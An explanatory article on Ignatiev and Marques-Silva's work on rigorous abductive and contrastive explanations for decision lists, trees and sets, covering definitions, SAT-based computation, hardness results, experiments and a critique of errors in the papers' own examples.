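# Alexey Ignatiev on explaining decision lists and why interpretable models still need explanations

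## What counts as an explanation of a decision list's prediction?

A decision list is a machine-learning model made of if-then rules in a fixed order. Each input gets the prediction of the first rule whose condition it meets. Because anyone can follow such a list, many researchers call decision lists "interpretable" and recommend interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva argue in two papers that the reason for a prediction can be hard to see even when the model is easy to read.

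Ignatiev is a computer scientist at Monash University in Melbourne. He works on automated reasoning, which uses programs to settle logical questions, and applies it to explaining machine-learning models. He wrote the two papers discussed here with Marques-Silva, who once supervised his postdoctoral work, and they share the views in both. In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) took an exact notion of explanation and showed how to compute such explanations for decision lists. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argued that people cannot be expected to find these explanations by reading the model.

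### Trees, lists and sets

Both papers are about classifiers, which assign each input to one of a finite number of classes. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) takes a small example from a textbook, a classifier that predicts whether a user will read or skip a book. It has four features with two values each: the author is known or unknown, the thread is new or a follow-up, the length is long or short, and the user reads at home or at work.

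A decision tree tests features one after another along a path from the root to a leaf, and the leaf gives the class. Here the root tests the length. If the book is long, the class is "skip". If it is short, the tree tests the thread, and a new thread leads to "read". If the thread is a follow-up, the tree tests the author and gives "read" for a known author and "skip" for an unknown one. No node tests where the user reads.

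The same classifier as a decision list has four rules:

1. If the book is long, skip.
2. Else if the thread is new, read.
3. Else if the author is known, read.
4. Else skip.

The last line is the default rule, which has no condition and applies to whatever is left. Each single condition, such as "length equals long", is a literal. A rule "fires" when it supplies the prediction. Rule 3 mentions only the author, but because of the word "else", it can fire only for a short book on a follow-up thread. Rules 1 and 2 fire for all the others.

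A decision set has no order, so every rule must state its condition in full: if long, skip; if short and new, read; if short, a follow-up and by a known author, read; if short, a follow-up and by an unknown author, skip. If the second rule left out "short", a long book on a new thread would satisfy two rules that give different classes, and the set would no longer give it a definite class. A decision set can also have a gap, which is an input that satisfies no rule. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no learning method that guarantees a decision set free of both faults, so they concentrated on trees and lists.

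### Two definitions

The feature space F is the set of all combinations of feature values, including those that never occur in the data. For the book classifier, it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 points. The model predicts a class κ(x) for each point x, and an instance is a point together with its predicted class. We write v for the input we want to explain and c for its class, so κ(v) = c.

An explanation, in this line of work, is a set of features. The set is sufficient if holding those features at the instance's values forces the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is irreducible if one cannot remove any feature without losing that property. An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a set X that is both. Sufficiency has this formal definition:

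∀ x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c

The model gives class c to every point that agrees with the instance on the features in X, whatever the values of its other features. An AXp explains why the model made this prediction, and it can be restated as a rule that holds without exception ("if these features have these values, the class is c"). Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, calls such explanations "localized", meaning that they are computed for a single instance but hold across the feature space.

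A contrastive explanation, or CXp, answers "why not another prediction?". It is an irreducible set Y for which

∃ x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ Y) and κ(x) ≠ c

The condition means that at least one choice of new values for the features in Y changes the predicted class when all other features stay the same. Any point x that satisfies the condition contains these new values, so a rejected loan applicant would learn which features to change and what to change them to. If the model has more than two classes, one can tighten the condition to require a particular class rather than any class other than c.

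An AXp is irreducible, but it can still be long, and it may not be the smallest, because an instance can have several AXps of different lengths. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced the same notion as a "PI-explanation" (for prime implicant, the equivalent term in logic) and illustrated it with university admissions. Their model looks at work experience, grades, an entrance exam and whether the student is applying for the first time. An applicant with all four in her favour is admitted, and her admission has three explanations: experience and grades; experience, the exam and first-time status; and grades, the exam and first-time status. On real voting data, where a model predicted a US congressman's party from 16 votes, Shih and colleagues counted 30 explanations for one prediction, and the shortest used nine votes.

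The term "abductive" comes from Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Abduction means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would explain it. Here the observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are the feature values. Shih, Choi and Darwiche had translated Bayesian network classifiers with yes-or-no outputs into decision diagrams. The abductive definition covers any model expressible as logical or numerical constraints, including neural networks. The two groups worked independently, and their definitions are equivalent.

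### A list of three rules

The 2021 paper has an example small enough to work through completely. There are five features, x1 to x5, each with the value 0, 1 or 2, and two classes, plus and minus:

1. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, predict minus.
2. Else if x3 is not 1, predict plus.
3. Else predict minus.

The instance has the value 1 for every feature. The first rule fires, and the prediction is minus. A few of the 243 points in the feature space show how the list behaves around it:

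| x1, x2, x3, x4, x5 | Rule that fires | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | first | minus |
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | first | minus |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | default | minus |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | default | minus |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | second | plus |
| 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | second | plus |

One AXp is {1, 2}. When x1 and x2 are both 1, the first rule fires and the later rules don't affect the prediction. The set is irreducible because the prediction can become plus if only x1 or only x2 is held at 1, as the last two rows of the table show.

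The other AXp is {3}. If x3 is fixed at 1, the second rule cannot fire, and the first rule and the default rule both predict minus. There is no third AXp. The list predicts plus exactly when x3 differs from 1 and so does at least one of x1 and x2. If a set omits feature 3 and also omits feature 1 or feature 2, changing the omitted features can turn the prediction to plus, so every sufficient set must contain {3} or {1, 2}.

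The second explanation is harder to see than the first. The first is the condition of the rule that fired, while the second uses a feature that does not occur in that rule, so finding it requires working out which predictions the rest of the list could produce. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva call it "less trivial (but still observable)". It is also shorter and more general, since it determines the prediction for 81 points of the feature space, compared with 27 for the first explanation, {1, 2}.

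The CXps are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Changing x3 alone doesn't change the prediction, because the first rule still fires. Changing x1, x2 or both without changing x3 doesn't either, because the default rule then applies and also predicts minus. The prediction does change if x1 and x3 are both set to 0, or if x2 and x3 are both set to 2. Features 4 and 5 occur in no rule, so they appear in no explanation of either kind.

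### How each kind of explanation determines the other

The AXp {1, 2} shares feature 1 with the CXp {1, 3} and feature 2 with the CXp {2, 3}, and the AXp {3} shares feature 3 with both CXps. A set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection is a hitting set of that collection. The AXps of an instance are exactly the irreducible hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa.

A set of features X is sufficient if the prediction cannot change when we hold the features in X fixed and let all the others vary. If the prediction can change, the features outside X contain a CXp. So X is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every CXp. The irreducible sufficient sets are therefore the irreducible hitting sets of the CXps, and by the same argument, the CXps are the irreducible hitting sets of the irreducible sufficient sets.

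Ignatiev and colleagues proved this in 2020 using a result from Reiter's 1987 paper *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, which studied how to find the broken parts of a misbehaving device. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the device's behaviour, and a diagnosis is an irreducible set of components whose failure would explain that behaviour. Reiter showed that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. The result carries over to predictions if we replace components with features and suppose, contrary to fact, that the model had predicted another class. An AXp then corresponds to a conflict set, since its values cannot all hold if the class is to differ, and a CXp corresponds to a diagnosis. Programs that list all the explanations of an instance rely on this duality.

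The hitting-set relation between AXps and CXps is also a good check on explanations that people find by eye, and it reveals an error in the 2020 paper. In one example, the book classifier predicts "read" for a short book on a new thread by a known author, which the user reads at work. Ignatiev and colleagues inspected the tree and gave {length, thread} as the only AXp. But {length, author} is also an AXp, because a short book by a known author gets "read" whether or not the thread is new. The prediction can be changed by changing the length alone or by changing thread and author together. These are the two CXps, and their irreducible hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}. One error in an illustration is weak evidence about readers in general, but these readers were specialists and the tree has only three tests.

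### What "rigorous" adds

Most common explanation tools work differently. LIME generates inputs close to the instance, records the model's predictions and fits a simpler model to them. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to score each feature's contribution to the prediction. Anchors is the closest to an AXp. It looks for a set of features that very probably keeps the prediction the same when the other features vary according to some distribution. Ignatiev and colleagues call these methods heuristic because they give no formal guarantee about the model. An explanation with such a guarantee is rigorous. An AXp guarantees that the prediction stays the same at every point of the feature space that matches the explanation. Shih and colleagues contrast this with Anchors by noting that the probability of the prediction staying the same is exactly 1.

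Suppose that, for the three-rule list, x3 equals 1 in 98 of every 100 inputs that a sampling tool draws. The prediction is then minus at least 98 percent of the time, so a tool with a 95 percent threshold could return an explanation that mentions no features. That explanation is adequate for typical inputs, but it doesn't help a person whose x3 is 0, because their prediction depends on x1 and x2.

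Heuristic tools can pick the right features. Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between CXps and the output of SHAP in their experiments. But a user of such a tool can't tell when it has gone wrong. A rigorous explainer of the kind in these two papers guarantees that its explanations are correct, but it needs the model itself, written out in logic, whereas LIME only needs to query the model.

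The guarantee applies only to the model, so an explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is bad. It also depends on the explainer's software being correct, and Marques-Silva notes that researchers have found bugs in a publicly available logic-based explainer.

Another difficulty is that the feature space includes combinations of values that could never occur. Suppose that, in the three-rule list, x3 is 1 whenever x1 is 1. Feature 1 alone would then determine the prediction for every input that can occur, and feature 2 would be redundant in the AXp {1, 2}. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) addresses the general problem. Taking such constraints into account can remove redundant features from explanations, but it can also make the explanations harder to compute.

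Ignatiev and colleagues did not at first find the case for applying all this to decision lists obvious. Their 2018 paper focused on neural networks and similar models, and in it they wrote that explanations for decision trees and decision sets could be obtained "directly from the model". They took that back in the 2021 and 2023 papers.

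## How does a SAT solver find these explanations, and how fast?

A reader can check by hand whether a set of features forces the prediction when a list has three rules, but with hundreds of rules the check may require searching a huge number of combinations. There are strong reasons to think that no fast method works for every list. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva therefore use a SAT solver for the search. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

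### Why lists are hard to explain

A SAT solver usually receives its formula as a set of clauses, each of which joins literals with "or", as in "x1 or not x2". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes every clause true. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is an NP-complete problem. This means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and that a method for finding solutions quickly would give such a method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

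Ignatiev and Marques-Silva showed how to turn any such formula into a decision list. Take the formula "(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3)". Its first clause fails exactly when x1 and x2 are both 0, and its second clause fails exactly when x1 is 1 and x3 is 0. Each way of failing becomes a rule that predicts minus:

1. If x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, predict minus.
2. Else if x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, predict minus.
3. Else predict plus.

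A point reaches the default rule only if it satisfies every clause, so the list predicts plus for some point exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Here the point (0, 1, 0) satisfies both clauses and gets plus. The translation takes very little time, so a fast way to tell whether a decision list ever predicts plus would also solve SAT quickly.

Finding even one AXp is hard for the same reason. The list predicts minus for any point that breaks the first clause. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the list predicts minus everywhere, so the only AXp for that point is the empty set. Otherwise, some other point gets plus, so every AXp contains at least one feature. A program that found one AXp in polynomial time could therefore solve SAT by checking whether the AXp was empty. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that no polynomial-time method can find an AXp of a decision list unless P = NP. Their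 proof is slightly different and uses the problem of deciding whether given feature values force a prediction.

The definitions in the 2023 paper exclude models that predict minus everywhere. Adding a feature z and putting the rule "if z = 0, predict plus" at the top of the list avoids this case. For a point with z = 1 and the prediction minus, every AXp must contain z, and z alone is an AXp exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

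Contrastive explanations are no easier to find. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved in 2023 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a list's prediction can change at all. Their proof also adds a feature z. All points with z = 0 get class 0, and for points with z = 1 the list predicts 1 only if every clause of the formula holds. The prediction for a point with z = 0 can therefore change exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For a list trained on real data, this question is usually trivial because some instance in the data gets another class. Copying that instance's values changes the prediction, and the hard part is cutting that change down to an irreducible one.

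Decision trees are easier because each path to a leaf contains all the conditions for following it. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, used this to find an AXp in polynomial time. A set of features is sufficient if it blocks every path to another class, meaning that at least one of the held values contradicts a condition on the path. The algorithm drops features one at a time and checks whether the rest still block all those paths. Their example is a tree for the function "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)" with the instance (1, 0, 1, 1), which gets class 1. Four paths lead to class 0. One is blocked only by feature 3 and another only by feature 4, so both features must stay. Together they also block the other two paths, so the AXp is {3, 4}.

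All CXps of a tree can also be found in polynomial time. Finding the smallest AXp is NP-hard even for trees, according to *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022). A rule in a list, by contrast, applies only to points that no earlier rule matches, and deciding whether any such point exists is a SAT problem. Izza and colleagues note that some functions have short decision lists but no short tree, so rewriting a list as a tree does not always help.

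The rules of a decision set state their conditions in full, so it is easy to tell whether the set ever predicts a given class, but finding an AXp is still hard. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that it is D^P-hard, assuming the set gives every point exactly one class. A problem in the complexity class D^P combines a question whose "yes" answers are quick to verify with one whose "no" answers are. Checking a proposed AXp involves asking whether it is irreducible and whether it is sufficient. A "yes" to the first question can be verified by giving, for each feature in the AXp, a point at which the prediction changes once that feature is free, while a single counterexample is enough to verify a "no" to the second.

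A French group that develops a different explainer has reached a similar view of decision lists. *PyXAI* (2026), a talk on that explainer, groups decision lists with random forests and neural networks as models for which nine reasoning tasks are NP-hard, and calls this "somewhat surprising".

### Writing the question as a formula

These results concern the worst case, and SAT solvers often handle large practical formulas well. To use one, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva write two groups of clauses for an instance v with class c. The hard clauses, which must always hold, require the list to predict a class other than c. There is also one soft clause for each feature, stating that the feature has its value in v, and the search may leave soft clauses out.

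The hard clauses follow from what it means for a rule to fire. Rule k fires if its own condition holds and no earlier condition does:

fires(k) = condition(k) and not condition(1) and … and not condition(k − 1)

The list predicts a class other than c when no rule for class c fires. The hard clauses therefore require that, for each rule k that predicts c, either condition(k) fails or an earlier rule's condition holds. If the default rule predicts c, they require an earlier rule's condition to hold.

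No assignment satisfies all the hard and soft clauses, because the soft clauses describe a point where the model predicts c and the hard clauses require another class. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is an irreducible set of soft clauses that contradicts the hard clauses. The model can't predict another class for any point with the feature values in an MUS, so the MUSes are exactly the AXps. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is an irreducible set of soft clauses whose removal makes the remaining clauses satisfiable. Changing the features in an MCS can change the prediction, so the MCSes are exactly the CXps. Efficient programs for finding MUSes and MCSes already existed for other applications, and the encoding lets them explain decision lists.

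### Finding one explanation

The 2021 paper illustrates the encoding with the function from the tree example, "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)". Each path of the tree becomes a rule, and a default rule comes last:

1. If x1 = 0 and x3 = 0, predict 0.
2. Else if x1 = 0, x3 = 1 and x4 = 0, predict 0.
3. Else if x1 = 0, x3 = 1 and x4 = 1, predict 1.
4. Else if x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, predict 0.
5. Else if x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 and x4 = 0, predict 0.
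6. Else if x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 and x4 = 1, predict 1.
7. Else if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, predict 1.
8. Else predict 1.

For the instance (1, 0, 1, 1), rule 6 fires and predicts 1. Its condition has four literals, one for every feature. Rules 3, 6, 7 and 8 predict 1, so the hard clauses require that none of them fire:

- For rule 3, its condition fails or one of conditions 1 and 2 holds.
- For rule 6, its condition fails or one of conditions 1 to 5 holds.
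- For rule 7, its condition fails or one of conditions 1 to 6 holds.
- For rule 8, one of conditions 1 to 7 holds.

No two of the seven conditions can hold at the same point, so together the hard clauses amount to "condition 1, 2, 4 or 5 holds". The search starts with all four features fixed at the instance's values and frees them one after another. Each time, the solver looks for a class 0 point that agrees with the values still fixed.

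| Feature freed | Values still held | Point of class 0? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | none | drop feature 1 |
| 2 | x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | none | drop feature 2 |
| 3 | x4 = 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1), by rule 1 | keep feature 3 |
| 4 | x3 = 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0), by rule 2 | keep feature 4 |

The AXp is {3, 4}, half the length of the rule that fired. Checking the conditions directly gives the same result as the table. Conditions 1 and 4 need x3 = 0, and conditions 2 and 5 need x4 = 0, so holding x3 and x4 at 1 rules out all four.

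The search needs only one pass over the features, because if freeing a feature lets the prediction change, freeing it after others have been freed will too. An instance with m features therefore needs at most m calls to the solver, although any single call could in principle take very long.

When an instance has several AXps, the order of the tests determines which one the search finds. In the three-rule list of the first section, the search ends with {3} if it tries to free feature 1 first, and with {1, 2} if it starts with feature 3.

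The opposite procedure finds a CXp. It starts from a point with a different class and resets the features one at a time to their values in the instance, keeping each reset only if the class stays different. The features that it cannot reset form the CXp.

### Listing all explanations

A user who gets only one AXp may miss a shorter or more useful one. To list them all, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva adapted MARCO, an algorithm for listing MUSes. Their version relies on the hitting-set duality between AXps and CXps and uses two solvers. The first proposes a smallest set of features that includes at least one feature from every CXp found so far and contains no AXp already reported. The second checks whether this set is sufficient.

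If the candidate is sufficient, it is an AXp, and the program reports it without shrinking it. A smaller sufficient set would also have shared a feature with every known CXp, so the first solver would have returned it instead. If the candidate is not sufficient, the features outside it contain a new CXp, which the program extracts and adds to the collection.

The three-rule list from the first section predicts minus if x1 and x2 are both 1, otherwise plus if x3 is not 1, and otherwise minus. For the instance with the value 1 everywhere, a run could go as follows:

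| Candidate | Sufficient? | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| {} | no | CXp {1, 3} |
| {1} | no | CXp {2, 3} |
| {3} | yes | AXp {3} |
| {1, 2} | yes | AXp {1, 2} |
| none left | – | the lists are complete |

After the first failure, both {1} and {3} share a feature with the only known CXp, and in this run the program happens to try {1}. After the second failure, feature 3 is the only one that belongs to both CXps, so the program tries {3} and reports it. Any new candidate must then exclude feature 3, so it needs feature 1 to share a feature with {1, 3} and feature 2 to share one with {2, 3}. This gives {1, 2}, after which no further candidate is possible, and the program has found both AXps and both CXps.

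The same algorithm also works with the roles reversed, so that it proposes CXps and collects AXps along the way. A simpler alternative lists the CXps directly and adds a clause after each one to stop the solver from finding it again.

### How fast it runs

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested all three methods on 72 public datasets, some of which researchers had used to study explanations and fairness. They split each dataset into five parts and trained five decision lists, leaving out a different part each time, which gave 360 lists. They trained the lists with CN2, a well-known rule learner from the 1980s, and left out newer methods that produce very short lists. The CN2 lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules, and the largest formula had 15,340 variables and 3,932,987 clauses. To test the solver on larger formulas, they chose a bulky encoding of the constraint that each feature has exactly one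 value.

The task was to find every explanation of every instance in the dataset, with a limit of 1,800 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory per list. All three methods finished for all 360 lists on an ordinary laptop. In their conference talk, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva said that every case took under 1,000 seconds. The MARCO-style search for AXps performed best overall. Listing the CXps directly was fastest on most lists but fell behind on some, probably because the clauses that block earlier answers accumulate. The program saves time by keeping the encoded list in the solver's memory from one instance to the next.

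The explanations themselves differed in number and length. The figures below are averages over instances, and the ranges run across the datasets.

| | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per instance | 1 to 22.7 | 1 to 20.8 |
| Average number of literals | 1 to 15.8 | at most 2.8 |

Most instances had a single AXp and several CXps. The 2020 paper on the duality reported the same pattern in tree ensembles, where AXps were fewer but longer than CXps. So a person who wants to know how to change a prediction will usually get a short answer, while the full reason for the prediction can have more than a dozen conditions.

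The fast runs are consistent with the hardness results, since lists learned from data need not resemble the hardest formulas. The runs are good evidence that a solver can quickly explain lists of the kind CN2 produces, including large ones, but they set no upper limit on the time other lists could take. The experiment also treated all data as categorical, so each numerical feature became a set of separate values with no order.

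### When the explainer has a bug

A bug in the explainer can void the guarantee behind an explanation. A CXp is easy to test by running the model on the changed input and checking whether the class changes. An AXp's sufficiency is harder to test because it concerns every input that matches the AXp, and it depends on the solver having found no counterexample. Researchers in automated reasoning have long certified solvers' answers so that a separate program can check them. But according to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), the first work on certified explanations covered only monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class.

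In November 2025 Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, a study of PyXAI. PyXAI is a public tool from a group at the University of Artois in France that computes logic-based explanations for decision trees and tree ensembles. The study compared PyXAI's output with the definitions of AXp and CXp and found many discrepancies. Some supposed AXps were not sufficient, and others were sufficient but not irreducible.

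PyXAI's developers responded in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"* and confirmed one bug. A random forest predicts by a vote among many trees, and PyXAI mishandled ties in forests with two classes, which made some explanations incorrect. The developers fixed the error and said such cases did not look frequent.

The developers attributed the other discrepancies mainly to a difference in definitions. In their example, a model approves a medication if the patient is over 5 and not over 30, or if the patient is over 5 and unvaccinated. The study's definition holds features at the instance's values, so for an unvaccinated patient aged 25, "age equals 25" is the only AXp. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions in the trees and gives two, "over 5 and not over 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". Vaccination status is superfluous in the second explanation under the study's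 definition but necessary under PyXAI's, since being over 5 does not guarantee approval. The developers also objected that the study had left out PyXAI's "domain theory", which records logical links between conditions, for example that anyone over 30 is also over 5.

This is a fair defence against the criticism that those explanations contain unnecessary features, and it means that users need to know which definition a tool follows. The defence does not apply to the tie-breaking error, which the developers called "clearly a bug".

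PyXAI's *Release Notes* describe a later problem of another kind. XGBoost, a library for training tree ensembles, had changed how it stores the starting score that it adds the trees' outputs to, so PyXAI produced some incorrect predictions and explanations with XGBoost versions newer than 1.7.3. PyXAI 2.0.0 corrected this. A perfect solver would not have helped, because the formula described a slightly different model from the one in use. An explainer for decision lists would fail in the same way if it read the rules in a different order from the software that makes the predictions. Comparing the two programs' predictions on many inputs can expose such a mismatch but cannot prove there is none.

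## Can a person read the explanation off the model?

In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that we can't expect people to find an AXp by reading a decision list, a decision tree or a decision set. This is why people need a SAT solver to find AXps for decision lists.

### From "interpretable" to "comprehensible"

Their argument starts from the problem of defining "interpretable". Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that many researchers call their models interpretable without defining the word, and that they want interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. One meaning he considers is "simulatability", which requires that a person can work through every step from input to prediction in a reasonable time. By this standard no type of model is interpretable in itself, because size matters too, and a very long rule list can be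 harder to follow than a small neural network.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev don't try to settle what "interpretable" means. They call a model comprehensible if a person can find a sufficient and irreducible set of features for a prediction by inspecting the model, without automated analysis. In 2021 Ignatiev and Marques-Silva had used a test of length instead: a model was not interpretable if its justification for some prediction was arbitrarily larger than a rigorous explanation. The 2023 argument has five steps:

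1. Advocates of interpretable models say that such a model is its own explanation, so a person should be able to answer "why this prediction?" by reading it.
2. A good answer is correct for every input that matches it and contains nothing superfluous, which makes it an AXp.
3. The obvious ways of reading trees and lists give correct answers, but these often contain superfluous features.
4. Finding an AXp of a decision list is computationally hard, so a cleverer way of reading will not work for every list.
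5. People therefore need software to explain even these models.

A model can be simulatable without being comprehensible. Anyone can follow a short list to its prediction, but an AXp also depends on what the list would have predicted for other inputs. Whether people need irreducible explanations is a separate question. The examples and experiment in the 2023 paper mainly support the third step.

### A tree with five tests

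The example for trees comes from Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, who developed an algorithm that finds provably optimal trees for yes-or-no features. The tree classifies tic-tac-toe boards. Its five features record whether player X holds the middle square (x1), top left (x2), bottom right (x3), bottom left (x4) and top right (x5). Three paths lead to class 0, and all others lead to class 1:

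- x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 0
- x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0
- x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0

The tree tests all five features before assigning class 1 to the instance (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). The simplest way to explain a tree's prediction is to name every feature on the path, which here gives {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. But x3 = 1 rules out the first path to class 0, and x5 = 1 rules out the other two, so the AXp is {3, 5} and the other three features are redundant.

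Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think it "apparent" that most people would not find {3, 5} by inspecting the tree, though they did not test this. A reader who knows to look at the paths to the other class has only three to check. Even experts can miss some AXps, though. For the instance (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* gives {2, 4} and {3, 5} as the AXps after "careful analysis", but the three paths show that {2, 5} and {3, 4} are AXps as well.

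Even an optimal tree like this one can be redundant, so a careless learning method can't be the cause. A tree must test its features in some order, and an early test may not matter to the prediction. For example, the function "x1 or x2 or … or xm" is 1 if any feature is 1, so a tree must test all m features before it can predict 0. Some path therefore finds 0 at the first m − 1 tests and 1 at the last. That last value alone determines the class, so the AXp has one feature while the path has m. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* proved that such gaps can be arbitrarily large even in the smallest possible tree, and that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without any redundancy.

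### A procedure for lists

For a decision list, the condition of the rule that fired may not be sufficient, because an earlier rule could fire instead once other features change. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev therefore propose a procedure with two steps:

1. Take all the features in the condition of the rule that fired.
2. For each earlier rule that predicts another class, find the first literal that the instance fails, and add its feature.

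The resulting manual explanation is always sufficient. The features from the second step stop every earlier rule for another class from firing, and those from the first step ensure that the original rule fires unless an earlier rule for the same class does.

It need not be irreducible. One of their examples is this list, with the instance (1, 1, 1, 1, 1):

1. If x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, predict 0.
2. Else if x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, predict 1.
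3. Else if all five features are 1, predict 1.
4. Else if x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x4 = 0, predict 1.
5. Else if x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x5 = 0, predict 1.
6. Else predict 0.

Rule 3 fires, so the manual explanation contains all five features. The AXp is {1, 2}, because rules 2 to 5 together cover every input with x1 = x2 = 1. The whole list is equivalent to "if x1 and x2 are both 1, predict 1, else predict 0". If it were written that way, the manual explanation would be {1, 2}, with no redundancy. The redundancy comes from the way someone wrote the list, and a learning method that looks for short lists would tend to remove it.

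Their next example is meant to be subtler. It has six features, although no rule uses x5:

1. If x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, predict 1.
2. Else if x2 = 1, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1, predict 0.
3. Else if x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, predict 1.
4. Else if x4 = 1 and x6 = 1, predict 0.
5. Else if x1 = 0 and x3 = 0, predict 1.
6. Else if x6 = 1, predict 0.
7. Else predict 1.

For the instance (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), rule 2 fires and predicts 0. Its condition gives {2, 4, 6}, which is not sufficient, because rule 1 would fire if x1 and x3 both became 1. The procedure adds feature 1, the first that fails in rule 1, and returns {1, 2, 4, 6}. Freeing each of these features in turn shows that none is redundant:

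| Feature freed | Change that gives class 1 | Rule that then fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 = 1, x3 = 1 | rule 1 |
| 2 | x2 = 0, x3 = 1 | rule 3 |
| 4 | x4 = 0, x3 = 1 | rule 3 |
| 6 | x6 = 0, x3 = 1 | rule 3 |

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev mention that this set is sufficient, but not that it is also irreducible. They then block rule 1 with feature 3 instead, which gives {2, 3, 4, 6}, and notice that feature 2 is redundant because rule 4 also predicts 0. They present the result, {3, 4, 6}, as the answer. It is shorter, but both sets are AXps, and their definition of "comprehensible" requires an irreducible explanation, not the smallest one. By that definition, their procedure succeeds on an example they chose to show how hard the task is. A small choice can still affect the result, since both ways of blocking rule 1 initially give four features, but with feature 3, one of the four (25 percent)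 is redundant.

### Errors in the printed examples

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev then consider the input (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the same list. Rule 5 fires, and the class is 1. They write that the default rule fires and that the class is 0, but the default rule also predicts 1. Their two explanations, {6} and {1, 4}, are correct for class 1. The procedure returns {1, 2, 3, 4} for this input. This can be reduced to {1, 4} but not to {6}, the shortest explanation, because it does not contain feature 6.

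The last example has seven features and the instance (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0):

1. If x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, predict 0.
2. Else if x1 = 1 and x5 = 1, predict 0.
3. Else if x2 = 1 and x4 = 1, predict 1.
4. Else if x1 = 1 and x7 = 1, predict 0.
5. Else if x4 = 0 or x6 = 1, predict 1.
6. Else if x4 = 0 or x6 = 0, predict 1.
7. Else if x2 = 0 or x6 = 1, predict 1.
8. Else predict 0.

Rule 3 fires, and the procedure gives {1, 2, 4}. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that {1, 2} is an AXp. They say feature 4 is redundant because a later rule would predict 1 if x4 were 0, but feature 2 has to stay because the input (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) would reach the default rule and get 0. They conclude that a reader has to consider the rules after the one that fired as well as those before it.

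That is wrong for the rules as printed. This input has x6 = 0, so rule 6 fires and predicts 1. Every input has x6 equal to 1 or 0, so no input gets past both rule 5 and rule 6. When x1 = 0, the prediction is always 1, so {1} alone is an AXp and feature 2 is redundant in {1, 2}. If rules 5 to 7 have "and" in place of "or", which is probably what the authors intended, the input gets 0 and {1, 2} is an AXp. {1, 6} is then also an AXp, and it uses a feature that the manual explanation lacks.

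These errors are weak evidence that people easily make mistakes when they read explanations off a list, because a mistyped connective or class label is a poor measure of how well someone can reason.

### How much redundancy do learned models have?

The experiment in the 2023 paper measures redundancy in models trained on public datasets. For each instance, a program constructed the manual explanation X and removed features until an AXp X′ remained. The redundancy is the share of features removed:

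redundancy = 100% × (|X| − |X′|) / |X|

The decision lists came from CN2, the rule learner used in the 2021 paper. The trees came from ITI (Incremental Tree Induction) and IAI (Interpretable AI), with IAI trees limited to a maximum depth of 6 or 8. For each dataset, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reported the lowest, average and highest redundancy over its instances. The highest average for any dataset was about 50 percent for CN2 lists, about 60 percent for IAI trees and more than that for ITI trees.

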